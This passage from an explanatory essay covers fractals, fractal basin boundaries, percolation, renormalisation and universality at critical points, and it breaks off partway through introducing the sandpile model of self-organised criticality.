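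The same concern applies to AI models of climate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that networks trained on the coarse-grained output of detailed simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' main climate statistics. But in idealised tests, learned models that lacked some of a system's variables failed to reproduce its response to external influences, which is what climate projections are meant to predict.

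## Fractals: structure at every scale and uncertain outcomes

Chaos makes it hard to predict a system's exact state. In some systems it is also hard to predict which of several attractors the system will settle on, because the boundary between starting states that lead to different attractors is a fractal. A fractal is a shape that shows new detail however far one magnifies it. The fractal dimension of the boundary determines how much a better measurement of the starting state improves the prediction.

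### Counting boxes

To find the box-counting dimension of a shape, cover it with a grid of boxes of side ε, count the boxes N(ε) that contain any part of it, and repeat with smaller and smaller boxes. If the count grows in proportion to ε^(−d), the dimension is d:

d = log N(ε) / log(1/ε), in the limit as ε shrinks to zero

Halving the boxes' side length doubles the count for a line and quadruples it for a filled square, so the formula gives them their usual dimensions of 1 and 2.

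The Cantor set has a box-counting dimension that is not a whole number. Its construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and removes the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for ever. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, each 1/3ⁿ long, so covering them takes 2ⁿ boxes of that size. The dimension is therefore log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.631, between the dimensions of a point (0) and a line (1). The total length left after n rounds is (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, yet the set has as many points as the whole interval.

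The Koch curve is made by replacing the middle third of a line segment with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle, then repeating this forever on every new segment. Each round produces four times as many segments, each a third as long, so the dimension is log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.262. The length grows by a third every round, without limit, but the curve has zero area.

Repeating a rule can produce the same shapes as these artificial-looking constructions. *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics* (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009) gives the example of the tent map, which can be written as x' = 3x for x up to ½ and x' = 3(1 − x) above it. A value in the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1 lands above 1 and then goes to minus infinity. A value that the rule sends into the middle third leaves the interval one step later. The values that never leave make up the Cantor set.

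### The length of a coast

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson measured coasts and borders by walking a pair of dividers along a map and counting the steps. For a circle, the total approaches a fixed length as the dividers close. For coasts it kept growing, and Richardson fitted it with the formula

L(G) = F · G^(1 − D)

where G is the length of a step, F is a constant and D is a number that differs from coast to coast. Mandelbrot (1967), in *How long is the coast of Britain?*, identified D as a dimension. The west coast of Britain, which Richardson had picked for its ragged look, has D = 1.25, so dividers set ten times closer give a coast 1.8 times as long. South Africa's coast, one of the smoothest in the atlas, has D = 1.02 and gets only about 5 per cent longer. The land border between Spain and Portugal comes out at 1.14.

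Mandelbrot proposed that a stretch of coast is a copy of the whole in a statistical sense, meaning that a map of a short stretch has the same sort of wiggles as a map of a long one. It is not an exact small copy, as a piece of the Koch curve is. In his 1967 paper, he concluded that the most one could say with perfect safety was that Richardson's formula is compatible with his proposal.

Mandelbrot, who coined the word "fractal" in 1975, later called the coastline paper a Trojan horse for fractional dimensions. Referees had objected to them in papers on noise and prices, but none of Mandelbrot's colleagues had a professional stake in coastlines. It was already known that measured length grows with precision. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus had written in 1954 that the left bank of the Vistula, measured precisely, could be hundreds of times longer than it is on a school map.

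### The Mandelbrot set

The best-known fractal comes from a rule about as short as the logistic map:

z' = z² + c

Here z and c are complex numbers, which one can picture as points in a plane. If z is the point (x, y) and c is the point (a, b), the rule is x' = x² − y² + a and y' = 2xy + b. The Mandelbrot set contains every value of c for which z, starting at 0, never gets more than 2 units from the origin, however many times the rule is applied. Once z passes that distance, it goes on to infinity.

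With c = 1, z takes the values 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, so 1 is outside the set. With c = −1, z alternates between 0 and −1, so −1 is inside. With c = i, the point one unit above the origin, z soon alternates between −1 + i and −i, so i is inside too. The picture of the set comes from testing every point of the plane this way and colouring the points inside the set black. Each point in the picture is a value of the control parameter c, and its colour shows how z behaves for that value.

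Along the horizontal axis of this picture, the rule is the familiar logistic map in other variables, with z = r(½ − x) and c = r/2 − r²/4. As r goes from 1 to 4, c goes from ¼ down to −2. The first period doubling, at r = 3, corresponds to c = −0.75. The period-3 window opens at c = −1.75, where there is a small, slightly distorted copy of the whole Mandelbrot set. Infinitely many such copies lie around the edge of the set, and each has smaller copies around its own edge.

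One measure of a picture's complexity is the length of the shortest message from which a distant reader could reconstruct it. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann (1988) said that a fractal of this kind is not complex at all by this measure, because the rule is the whole message. But the measure leaves out the work of generating the picture and the difficulty of working out the rule from it.

The short rule that defines the Mandelbrot set is not a short summary of the detail in any part of it. Describing a region 10⁻¹⁵ across also requires its position, which takes about fifteen digits for each coordinate and is already longer than the rule. The reader then has to run the rule separately for every point, and the runs get long near the edge of the set. The point c = −0.75 + 0.01i takes about 315 steps to escape, and c = −0.75 + 0.001i, ten times closer to the edge, takes about 3,140. A point that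 has not escaped after a million steps may still do so later, unless one can prove otherwise, for example by finding a stable cycle.

Shishikura, in *The Hausdorff dimension of the boundary of the Mandelbrot set*, proved that every piece of the edge, however small, has dimension 2, the same as a filled square and the highest possible in a plane. Hausdorff dimension allows boxes of different sizes and is never larger than the box-counting dimension, so here both are 2. The result is surprising because the edge contains no filled patch of any size, and mathematicians had conjectured that its area is zero. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein has found a fractal edge between the settings at which small neural networks train successfully and those at which training fails.

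### Stretching and folding

A chaotic system has to stretch sets of nearby states, since small differences grow, and fold them back, since the motion stays bounded. In a system with friction, the region the states occupy also shrinks. Repeating these operations produces a fractal, much as kneading produces layers in dough.

Suppose the starting states fill a square. One step stretches the square to twice its width and squeezes it to a third of its height, then cuts the resulting strip in half and puts one half at the bottom of the original square and the other at the top. The states now fill two layers, leaving the middle third empty. The next step gives four layers, each a ninth as high as the square, and the one after that gives eight. Repeating the step forever produces an attractor whose layers meet a vertical line in the Cantor set, which has dimension 0.631. Each layer is also an ordinary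 horizontal line, which adds 1, so the attractor has dimension 1.631. Real systems fold the strip instead of cutting it, which makes the layers less regular.

An attractor with this kind of structure is called a strange attractor. The strange attractor of Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid has a dimension of about 2.06, so it is close to a surface but has infinitely many thin layers.

Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism*, works through a mechanical example. A particle slides with friction in a landscape with two valleys while a periodic force pushes it from side to side:

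x'' + γx' − 4x + 4x³ = f sin(ωt)

In this equation, x' is the particle's speed and x'' its acceleration. With γ = 0.632, f = 1.0688 and ω = 2.2136, the particle ends up in one of the two valleys and moves chaotically there forever. Plotting its position and speed once per push gives a strange attractor of dimension 1.18 in each valley. Errors grow in one direction at a rate of 0.135 and shrink in another at 0.767. Kaplan and Yorke's formula uses these two Lyapunov exponents to estimate the dimension as 1 + 0.135/0.767, which is also 1.18.

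### Which attractor will it be?

The basin of attraction of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. Sommerer's particle has two basins, one for each valley. Without the periodic push, a smooth curve separates them, and the outcome is uncertain only if the starting state is closer to that curve than the measurement error. Measuring ten times more accurately makes the band of uncertain starting states ten times narrower. With the push, the boundary is a fractal, and the same improvement in accuracy shrinks the set of uncertain starting states by less than a factor of ten.

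Aguirre and colleagues describe how stretching and folding can produce such a boundary. In their example, the system stretches and folds a rectangle of starting states into an S-shape, parts of which stick out on both sides of the original rectangle. The rectangle can be divided into seven vertical stripes. After one step, stripes 1 and 5 have moved out on the left and will go to the left attractor, while stripes 3 and 7 have moved out on the right and will go to the right attractor. Stripes 2, 4 and 6 are still inside. At the next step, each of these splits into seven thinner stripes in the same way, and so on. The starting states that never leave form a Cantor set of vertical lines, which is the boundary.

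If the stripes are equally wide, a measurement has to be seven times finer to resolve the next step, but the undecided share falls only from 1 to 3/7. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) gave the general law. If ε is the measurement error and f the fraction of starts whose outcome is uncertain, then

f(ε) ∝ ε^a, with a = N − D

where N is the dimension of the space of starting states and D that of the boundary. Box-counting explains why. It takes about ε^(−D) boxes to cover the boundary, and each has volume ε^N, so the uncertain region has a volume of about ε^(N − D). For the equal stripes a is 0.44, and for Sommerer's particle it is 0.85.

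| a | Dimension of the boundary in a plane | Improvement in measurement that halves the uncertain fraction | Improvement that cuts it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (smooth) | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.85 | 1.15 | 2.3 times | 15 times |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | about 10³⁰ times | 10¹⁰⁰ times |

When the exponent a is 0.2, halving the uncertain fraction requires a measurement 32 times more accurate, because 32^0.2 = 2. If 40 per cent of outcomes are uncertain, making the measurement a thousand times more accurate still leaves 10 per cent uncertain. The edge of the Mandelbrot set is more extreme because its dimension D is 2, which gives a = 0. Near the edge, the fraction of c values that cannot be classified falls more slowly than any power of the error.

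To estimate *a*, researchers pick many random starting points, move each one slightly in both directions, and count how often the outcome changes. They then repeat this with smaller shifts and measure how fast the count falls.

A system can have fractal structure and uncertain outcomes without a chaotic attractor. A pendulum that swings over three magnets always comes to rest at one of them. Each magnet has a basin, the set of starting conditions that lead to it. The boundary between the basins can be fractal because the pendulum may swing irregularly for a while before it settles. When there are three or more outcomes, every point on the boundary may touch all the basins, and a small error in a starting condition near such a boundary leaves every outcome possible. In 1879 Arthur Cayley tried to work out which starting guesses lead Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated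 correction, to each of the three cube roots of 1. The basins form a pattern of this kind, which nobody saw until computers drew it a century later.

McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical systems. Researchers have since found them in some laboratory experiments and in models of forced pendulums, competing species, predators and prey, and stars escaping from galaxies. Most of these models have only a few variables, so they are weak evidence about how common fractal boundaries are in systems with thousands of interacting parts. The exponent a measures only how fast the uncertain fraction falls, not how large it is to begin with. In Sommerer's example, the outcome is certain across large areas of starting states, including most of those near the two attractors.

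### Riddled basins

Some systems have no such safe areas. In a riddled basin, every starting state that leads to one attractor has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different attractor.

The mathematician James Alexander noticed the first case when two attractors on a computer plot seemed to cross, which should be impossible. He and colleagues then proved that the riddling was real. Other researchers suspected that it depended on the unusual formula involved, which was not smooth as the laws of mechanics are. Sommerer and Edward Ott answered them in 1993 with a particle that obeys Newton's laws. They let the particle from the two-valley example move sideways as well, in a landscape whose left and right halves are mirror images. A particle that starts exactly on the centre line stays on it and moves as before, so the two old attractors survive. They also attract particles from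 off the line, but only weakly, with an average exponent of −0.012. During some stretches of the motion sideways deviations grow, and a particle that goes through enough of these stretches leaves the neighbourhood of one attractor and may end up on the other.

The exponent a in a riddled basin is at or near zero, so better measurement hardly improves prediction. One can still predict the statistics by starting many particles in a small patch and counting how many end up in each valley. Riddling needs a special condition, usually a symmetry that keeps some motions on a line or surface for ever. No real device is perfectly symmetric, so the mixing of outcomes probably stops at some small scale, though that scale may be too fine to measure.

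### Is nature fractal?

After Mandelbrot's *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), many scientists came to believe that coasts, clouds, cracks and much else are fractal over a wide range of scales. Avnir, Biham and colleagues tested this in *Is the Geometry of Nature Fractal?* (1998) by collecting every experimental paper in the *Physical Review* journals from 1990 to 1996 that reported a fractal dimension, and noting the range of scales over which the data followed the power law. The ranges in the 96 reports centred on 1.3 decades, meaning that the coarsest scale was about 20 times the finest, and most were between half a decade and two decades. A Koch curve that covers one decade has gone through only about two rounds of construction, which is too few to call it a fractal.

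Some limits are unavoidable, because a material has no detail finer than its atoms or grains and none coarser than the sample. But most of the reports also lacked a theory to explain why a power law should hold. Avnir and colleagues still wanted experimenters to keep using the method, because a power law compactly describes a messy shape even over a short range. They thought the label "fractal" unnecessary but probably too well established to change.

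In *Is Nature Fractal?*, Mandelbrot replied that one should judge a field by its best work, not by the average of its hasty claims. He conceded that fractals "are not everywhere", but said that many studies had begun with data spanning a few decades of scale and later extended to more. Measurements of the roughness of broken metal, for instance, now followed a power law over five decades. In a letter published alongside, Peter Pfeifer, who had worked with Avnir on short-range fractals, objected that the number of decades is a poor test by itself. In important cases, he and Avnir had checked the fractal interpretation against all the other available data.

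Avnir and colleagues answered with Mandelbrot's own examples. Richardson's coastline data span about 1.3 decades on average, exactly the middle of the range of values in their survey. A well-known 1984 study of metal fracture seemed to cover four decades, but it plotted perimeter against area. A factor of 100 in area is only a factor of 10 in length, so the study covered two decades of length. The same correction reduces the range for clouds from six decades to three. Avnir and colleagues treated rough surfaces and records over time separately from other fractals, because an experimenter can make such surfaces and records as long as desired.

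The survey is good evidence against the sweeping claim that nature is fractal. It measures what experimenters reported, not what nature contains, and some ranges were short only because the instruments could go no further. But people who make the claim still need data to support it. Mandelbrot's five decades for metal are a counterexample unless rough surfaces belong in a separate category, and that exception seems a little convenient. Pfeifer is also right that a short power law with a known mechanism deserves more trust than a long one without, but many of the reports had neither a long range nor a known mechanism.

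The philosopher Orly Shenker had gone further in *Fractal geometry is not the geometry of nature* (1994), arguing that no natural object is a fractal, properly understood, though fractals may serve as rough approximations. That seems too strict. No planet is a perfect sphere, but astronomers can still treat planets as spheres at the scales where the approximation holds. Prediction requires knowing those scales. Someone who has measured a coast with rulers from 10 to 200 kilometres can estimate its length for a 50-kilometre ruler, but has little basis for estimating it for a one-metre ruler.

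A mechanism can justify extrapolating beyond the measured range. In one growth model, particles wander at random until they touch a cluster and stick to it. The tips of the branches catch most particles before they can reach the gaps, so in a plane the cluster grows into a sparse tree with a dimension of about 1.7. The rule has no preferred scale between one particle and the whole cluster. Avnir and colleagues accept some growth processes of this sort as well-founded fractals, as well as matter at a critical point, where the theory also has no preferred scale.

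## Critical points: why different systems can obey the same law

In a phase transition, a system's behaviour changes in kind as a control parameter passes some value. Most familiar transitions are abrupt. When water boils in a kettle, it turns directly into steam about 1,600 times less dense. At a critical point, the system instead changes continuously from one phase to the other, and fluctuations occur at all scales. Physicists have found numerical laws that hold near such points for systems made of entirely different things. The simplest example is percolation, which needs only a grid and random numbers.

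### Filling a grid at random

In percolation, each site of a very large grid is filled with probability p, independently of the others. Filled sites that connect through neighbours form a cluster. Clusters contain only a few sites when p is small, but one stretches from edge to edge when p is large. On an infinite grid, the change happens at a single value of p, the threshold p_c. Stauffer (2007), in *Scaling Properties, Fractals, and the Renormalisation Group Approach to Percolation*, gives the threshold as 0.5927 for the square grid, a value known only from simulation, and exactly ½ for the triangular grid.

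The chemist Paul Flory used a theory of this kind in 1941 to describe how rubber hardens as its molecules link up. Quanta Magazine's *‘Stunning’ Percolation Proof Solves Decades-Old Puzzle About Phase Transitions* (2026) traces the grid model to coal. In the 1940s Rosalind Franklin measured the tiny holes that let fluids through some coals and not others. About a decade later, Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley turned the problem into mathematics because they wanted to understand the carbon filters in gas masks. In their version, the links between sites, rather than the sites themselves, are open or closed at random. Percolation is only barely a complex system, since filling one site doesn't affect the next. All its interesting behaviour comes from how the sites connect.

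An order parameter is a quantity that is zero in one phase and not in the other. Here it is P, the share of all sites that belong to the infinite cluster. Just above the threshold it follows a power law:

P ∝ (p − p_c)^β

In two dimensions β = 5/36, which makes the rise very steep. Moving a hundred times closer to the threshold only about halves P.

The correlation length ξ is the typical width of the finite clusters. It grows without limit as p approaches the threshold from either side:

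ξ ∝ |p − p_c|^(−ν)

In two dimensions ν = 4/3, so halving the distance to the threshold makes the clusters about 2.5 times wider. Numbers like β and ν are called critical exponents. At the threshold itself the correlation length is infinite, so there are clusters of every size and the pattern has no characteristic scale. The largest cluster is a fractal of dimension 2 − β/ν = 91/48, or about 1.90.

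P starts from zero only if there is no infinite cluster exactly at the threshold. Mathematicians proved this long ago for two dimensions and later for eleven or more, but the three-dimensional case was still on Quanta Magazine's list of major open questions in August 2026, a month before AI settled it. Blanc-Renaudie (2026), in *Notes on Kozma and Nitzan's proof of $\theta(p_c)=0$*, explains that Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan had already reduced the problem to one inequality, which specialists doubted and thought very hard to prove. The inequality is that if every point in a set A has at least a chance m of connecting to a point b, then the chance of a third point connecting to both A and b is at least m times its chance of connecting to A. Given this, an infinite cluster at the threshold would imply one inside a slab of limited thickness, which contradicts an earlier theorem.

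The AI's proof consisted of 100,000 lines of computer-checked code and a manuscript that Blanc-Renaudie found nearly unreadable. The human rewrite is a few pages long. *On the proof of the Kozma-Nitzan conjecture* (2026) also cites Anthropic's machine-checked proof for all dimensions two and above.

### Why a small patch gives little warning

Suppose an observer can see only a patch of 10 by 10 sites on a huge square grid. The grid has no infinite cluster at p = 0.58 but has one at p = 0.60. The patch contains 58 filled sites on average in the first case and 60 in the second, a difference smaller than the variation between patches, which is about 5 either way. The clusters also look much the same, because the observer cannot tell from a patch narrower than the correlation length whether a cluster that leaves it ends soon afterwards or goes on for ever.

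In December 2025 five mathematicians in Zurich proved that large clusters cut off from an infinite one are extremely rare at any p above the threshold, on every infinite network whose nodes all have the same surroundings. According to Quanta Magazine, their argument relies on the boundary of a large isolated cluster. The longer the boundary, the more places where a chain of open links could join the cluster to an infinite one, and the cluster stays isolated only if no chain does so at any of them.

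A small system has the same problem as a small patch. On a grid of 2 by 2 sites, a filled path runs from left to right if either row is full, which has probability 2p² − p⁴. This probability rises gradually, from 17 per cent at p = 0.3 to 87 per cent at p = 0.8, with no recognisable threshold. The range of p over which this rise occurs shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/ν), where L is the length of a side, so in two dimensions a grid a hundred times wider has a transition about 32 times narrower. Anyone who extrapolates from small systems to large ones may therefore miss a threshold, a concern also raised about sudden gains in language models.

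Researchers turn the blur to their advantage. They simulate grids of several sizes and look for the values of p_c, β and ν that make all the curves fall on top of one another:

P = L^(−β/ν) · f((p − p_c) L^(1/ν))

*Universality class of triad dynamics on a triangular lattice* examines a model of friendly and hostile relationships in which triangles of links change until they are socially balanced. A very large cluster forms, as in ordinary two-dimensional percolation, but the ratio of critical exponents β/ν is 0.297 rather than percolation's 0.104. A spanning cluster therefore isn't enough to show that a system follows percolation's laws.

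The mathematician Oded Schramm conjectured that a network's threshold, p_c, depends almost entirely on its local structure, and Quanta Magazine (2023) reported a proof covering many important networks. Knowing the local structure can give a good estimate of p_c, even when a local view of the filled sites does not reveal whether the system is above or below it.

### One renormalisation by hand

Renormalisation is repeated coarse-graining. Each step consists of replacing small groups of parts with single parts and working out the rule for the new ones. School algebra is enough to do this on the triangular grid.

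Divide the sites into triangles of three, so that each site belongs to exactly one triangle. Replace each triangle by a single new site, and fill it if at least two of the three old sites were filled. The new sites again form a triangular grid. It has a third as many sites, so its spacing is √3 times larger. All three old sites are filled with probability p³, and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the new filling probability is

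p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

One can apply this formula repeatedly, like the logistic map, but each step moves to a larger scale instead of a later time. Setting p' = p gives the fixed points 0, ½ and 1. The values 0 and 1 correspond to the empty and full grids. At ½ the grid looks the same after coarse-graining, as expected at a critical point, and ½ is the exact threshold.

If p starts at 0.49, just below the critical value of 0.5, it falls to 0.450 after four steps, 0.261 after eight and 0.075 after ten. Starting from 0.51, it rises to 0.925 after ten steps. Each site then represents a block 243 original sites across, and at that scale the first grid is almost empty and the second almost full. After only four steps, when each site represents a block 9 original sites across, both grids are still close to evenly split between empty and full.

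The exponent comes from how fast p moves away from ½. The slope of the formula is 6p − 6p², which is 3/2 at p = ½, so each step multiplies a small distance from the threshold by 3/2. The clusters themselves have not changed size, but the spacing is √3 times larger, so the correlation length measured in spacings is √3 times smaller. Putting both into the power law for ξ gives

(3/2)^(−ν) = 1/√3, so ν = ln √3 / ln (3/2) ≈ 1.355

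The exact value is 4/3. *Quantum site percolation on triangular lattice and the integer quantum Hall effect* (2008) uses the same calculation and notes that the error is only 1.6 per cent.

That result is more accurate than the method justifies. Two neighbouring triangles can both have a majority of filled sites without a filled path running between them, so the new grid does not always preserve connections. *Percolation and Deconfinement in SU(2) Gauge Theory* calls the replacement of groups by single sites "not completely legitimate". The method is less accurate on the square grid. If we use blocks of 2 by 2 and fill the new site when a path crosses the block from left to right, then p' = 2p² − p⁴. The fixed point is 0.618 instead of 0.593, which is tolerable, but the slope there is 1.528 and lengths change by a factor of 2, so ν is 1.64, which is 23 per cent too high. Larger blocks give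 better results, and accurate work uses other forms of renormalisation or direct simulation.

### Magnets and fluids

The Ising model adds interaction. Each site of a grid has a spin, a tiny magnet that points up or down. A pair of neighbours has energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they don't, and an arrangement with total energy E occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At high temperature the spins are disordered, because there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. Below a critical temperature T_c, the lower energy of the ordered arrangements outweighs their smaller number, and most spins point the same way. The order parameter is the magnetisation, the average of the spins, which vanishes as (T_c − T)^β as T rises to T_c.

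A fluid has a critical point too. As a sealed container of liquid carbon dioxide and its vapour warms at the right overall density, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at 31 °C their densities are equal and the surface between them disappears. The order parameter is the difference in density. Near the critical point, patches of higher and lower density grow towards the wavelength of light, and the clear fluid turns milky. One can link the two systems by dividing the fluid into small cells and calling a cell "up" if it holds a molecule and "down" if it is empty. Molecules attract their neighbours, much as neighbouring spins tend to align. This model is very inaccurate for carbon dioxide, whose molecules are not confined to cells.

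It nevertheless gives the right exponents. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted densities for eight substances, including neon, oxygen and methane. When he rescaled the data by each substance's critical temperature and density, the points lay on one curve, with β close to ⅓. The standard theory, which goes back to van der Waals, had predicted ½. In the table below, γ describes how strongly magnetisation responds to a small magnetic field, or density to a small change in pressure. In percolation it describes the growth of the average cluster size. The percolation values are Stauffer's.

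| System | β | γ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation, two dimensions (exact) | 0.139 | 2.39 | 1.333 |
| Percolation, three dimensions (simulated) | 0.41 | 1.80 | 0.88 |
| Ising model, two dimensions (exact) | 0.125 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Ising model, three dimensions (calculated) | 0.326 | 1.237 | 0.630 |
| Liquid and gas (measured) | 0.32 to 0.33 | about 1.24 | about 0.63 |
| Iron fluoride, FeF₂ (measured) | 0.325 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
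| Magnets and fluids, if each part felt only the average of the others | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Iron fluoride is a crystal in which neighbouring atomic magnets tend to point in opposite directions, so its order parameter measures how well they alternate. Carbon dioxide and iron fluoride are very different materials, but all three of their exponents agree within measurement error. They belong to the same universality class, a group of physically different systems that obey the same scaling laws near their critical points.

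Magnets can belong to different classes. In ordinary iron, the atomic magnets can point in any direction, which gives a calculated β of about 0.37. In iron fluoride, the crystal restricts them to a single axis, so its critical behaviour is more like that of carbon dioxide than that of iron.

### What fixes the class

The first factor is dimension. In a single row of spins, a break between an up stretch and a down stretch takes a fixed amount of energy, and a long enough row has so many places for a break that some always occur. The row therefore never becomes magnetic above absolute zero. Percolation on a line fails for a similar reason. Stauffer notes that a gap turns up about every 1/(1 − p) sites, so nothing spans a long line unless every site is filled. Both transitions exist in two and three dimensions, but with different exponents. Some layered crystals whose magnetic atoms interact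 almost only within each layer have a measured β of about 0.12, close to the two-dimensional value of 0.125. Above four dimensions for the Ising model, and six for percolation, each part has so many neighbours that fluctuations average out and the exponents become simple fractions.

The symmetry of the order parameter also matters, as the two kinds of magnet show, and so does the range of interaction. If every spin influences distant spins strongly enough, each responds to something close to the overall average, and the exponents in the last row of the table apply even in three dimensions.

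The transition happens at a different point in each system. Carbon dioxide has its critical point at 31 °C and water at 374 °C. The percolation threshold for filled sites is 0.697 on a honeycomb grid, 0.593 on a square grid and 0.5 on a triangular grid, although the exponents are the same on all three. The constants of proportionality in the power laws also differ between systems, but Stauffer notes that certain ratios of them are universal.

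Renormalisation explains this division. A full description of a fluid or magnet has many parameters, and near a fixed point each coarse-graining multiplies deviations from that point by fixed factors. For the three-dimensional Ising class, doubling the block size multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by about 3. It multiplies the most persistent of the other details, such as the strength of forces between second neighbours, by about 0.56. After ten doublings, the temperature difference has grown about 60,000-fold and the detail has shrunk to 0.3 per cent of its original size. Physicists call the growing deviations relevant and the shrinking ones irrelevant. An irrelevant detail can still shift the critical temperature, but it can't alter the exponents, because those depend only on the growth factors at the fixed point. Feigenbaum's constant is universal for the same reason,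 except that the renormalisation applies a map repeatedly instead of enlarging blocks.

*Why Complexify?* (Dodds, 2024) lists a more familiar case of universality, the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent random quantities approaches a bell curve whatever their individual distributions look like, provided their spread is finite. The curve depends only on the averages and spreads of those distributions.

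This also justifies studying crude models. As Goldenfeld argues in *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023), a model in the right class describes the transition with quantitative accuracy, even if it describes the material badly in other respects.

### Where the law stops

Universality is a generalisation about complex systems that works, and its success depends on conditions that one can state in advance:

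- The transition has to be continuous. A jump such as ordinary boiling has a finite correlation length throughout, so coarse-graining soon runs out of structure before the details have faded.
- The system has to be near its critical point. In carbon dioxide, 0.3 degrees away, the correlation length is roughly 15 nanometres, or a few dozen molecules. Much further out, the shape of the molecules matters again.
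- The sample has to be much larger than the correlation length. This is rarely a problem for matter: in a cube of 10²³ atoms, finite size blurs the critical temperature by about one part in a trillion.
- The quantity has to be one that the class determines. Stauffer warns that the exponent for electrical conduction through a percolating material differs between grids and overlapping spheres, and that the way an Ising magnet changes over time can depend on which rule flips its spins.

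The second condition is the most restrictive because an experimenter usually has to set the temperature with great care. Some researchers believe, however, that systems such as earthquakes and forest fires reach a critical point on their own. Stauffer adds that some people still doubted in 2007 whether the exponents of percolation apply to real polymers, the application Flory had in mind.

Even in the best cases, discrepancies remain between experiment and theory. Physicists know the class of the critical point at which liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. An experiment on the Space Shuttle, where weightlessness keeps the pressure even throughout the sample, gave a value of 0.6709 for the critical exponent ν, while the best calculations give 0.6718. The difference of 0.13 per cent is small, but several times larger than the stated errors.

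Proofs of universality have come more slowly than measurements of it. Hansen and Manolescu (2026), in *Universality of Large-Scale Geometry For Critical Random-Cluster Models*, proved it for a large family of two-dimensional grids. Their models take percolation with random links and multiply the probability of each pattern by q for every cluster in it, so q = 1 is ordinary percolation and q = 2 corresponds to the Ising model. For any q from 1 to 4, the large clusters at the critical point have the same statistics on square, triangular and hexagonal grids, and the discrepancy between grids shrinks as a power of the grid spacing.

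The proof turns one grid into another by repeatedly swapping triangles of links for three-pointed stars. In ordinary percolation, let each side of a triangle be open with probability p and each arm of the star with probability 1 − p. The three corners then have the same connection probabilities in both shapes if p³ − 3p + 1 = 0, which gives p = 0.347. This is the threshold for links on the triangular grid, and 1 − p = 0.653 is the threshold on the hexagonal one. The main difficulty is showing that the swaps barely move the large clusters. For most values of q, including q = 1, the theorem shows that the grids share the same large-scale behaviour but does not establish what that behaviour is.

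### Do irrelevant details explain anything?

Philosophers dispute what kind of explanation this is. Robert Batterman has argued for two decades that it does not fit the usual picture, in which large-scale facts are explained by deriving them from the parts. If a physicist derived the exponents of carbon dioxide from its molecules and those of iron fluoride from its atoms, both derivations would be correct, but they would not explain why the exponents match. In *Universality and RG Explanations*, Batterman (2017) treats universality as the stability of large-scale behaviour under changes to the microscopic details, and asks for an explanation of that stability. Renormalisation provides one by showing that the differences between the materials are irrelevant.

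Batterman's more contentious step is to argue that the explanation requires an infinite correlation length. As *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) summarises his argument, a finite system always has some characteristic length, such as the spacing of its atoms, which differs from one material to the next. The systems can be compared only when the correlation length is infinite, because these differences then no longer matter. Since no real sample is infinite, the explanation would rest on something that no description of the actual atoms contains.

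Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger reply that the explanation works by finding what the systems have in common. *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?* (Reutlinger, 2016) argues against Batterman, who denies this. Carbon dioxide and iron fluoride share a dimension, a symmetry and a short range of interaction, and showing that their other features don't matter is part of showing that these do. Saatsi and Reutlinger, in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, argue that explaining the exponents means knowing how they would differ if something else, such as the number of dimensions, were different. On that view the infinite limit is a device for working out this dependence. Butterfield, in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), defends the older idea that reduction means deriving the laws of a higher level from those of a lower one, and holds that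 renormalisation fits it.

Batterman has since clarified that the explanation needs infinities in the mathematics but not infinite objects. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) disputes that even the mathematics needs them, and sketches a way to find the fixed points without them. The hand calculation above gives the sceptics some support, since its fixed point and slope came from three sites and a cubic equation. But it also shows a weakness of working with blocks of sites, which gave 1.355 for one grid and 1.64 for another, although both grids belong to the same class. Those two results alone would suggest that the exponents differ. In *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, Franklin argues that renormalisation by blocks does not adequately explain universality, whereas the version based on continuous fields does.

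Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, takes a middle position that seems about right. The crucial assumption, that a critical system looks the same at every scale, can be explained by the parts and their interactions, so nothing mysterious enters at the higher level. Yet replacing the renormalisation argument with a list of molecular facts would lose the explanation of why different materials obey the same law. The practical consequences are the same whoever is right. A physicist who knows only that a new fluid has short-range forces can predict its exponents to within about one per cent, but has to know a good deal about its molecules, or do the experiment, to find its critical temperature.

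## Do complex systems in general share common laws?

The best argument that complex systems in general share laws is that some of them do. Near its critical point, carbon dioxide obeys the same scaling laws as a crystal of iron fluoride. But an experimenter has to set the temperature very carefully to reach that point, and nobody tunes a stock market in this way. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) argued in *Self-Organized Criticality* that many large systems move to a critical point by themselves and stay there.

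If that is right, power laws should be common in nature, because a system at a critical point has no typical scale. Researchers had already reported power laws in earthquakes, river flows and much else. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) recounts that power laws became central to the physics of phase transitions in the 1960s and 1970s, and soon afterwards to fractals and this new theory.

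### A pile that tunes itself

The model is a square grid with a whole number on each site. The number stands for the steepness of a sandpile at that place, but is easier to picture as a count of grains. A site with more than three grains topples, losing four and giving one to each of its four neighbours. Grains pushed over the edge disappear. Toppling continues until every site has three or fewer grains, and then another grain lands on a random site.

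Here is one avalanche on a grid of 3 by 3, started by a grain that lands in the centre:

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 3 2 | 2 3 3 | 0 2 1 |
| The grain lands | 1 3 2 | 2 4 3 | 0 2 1 |
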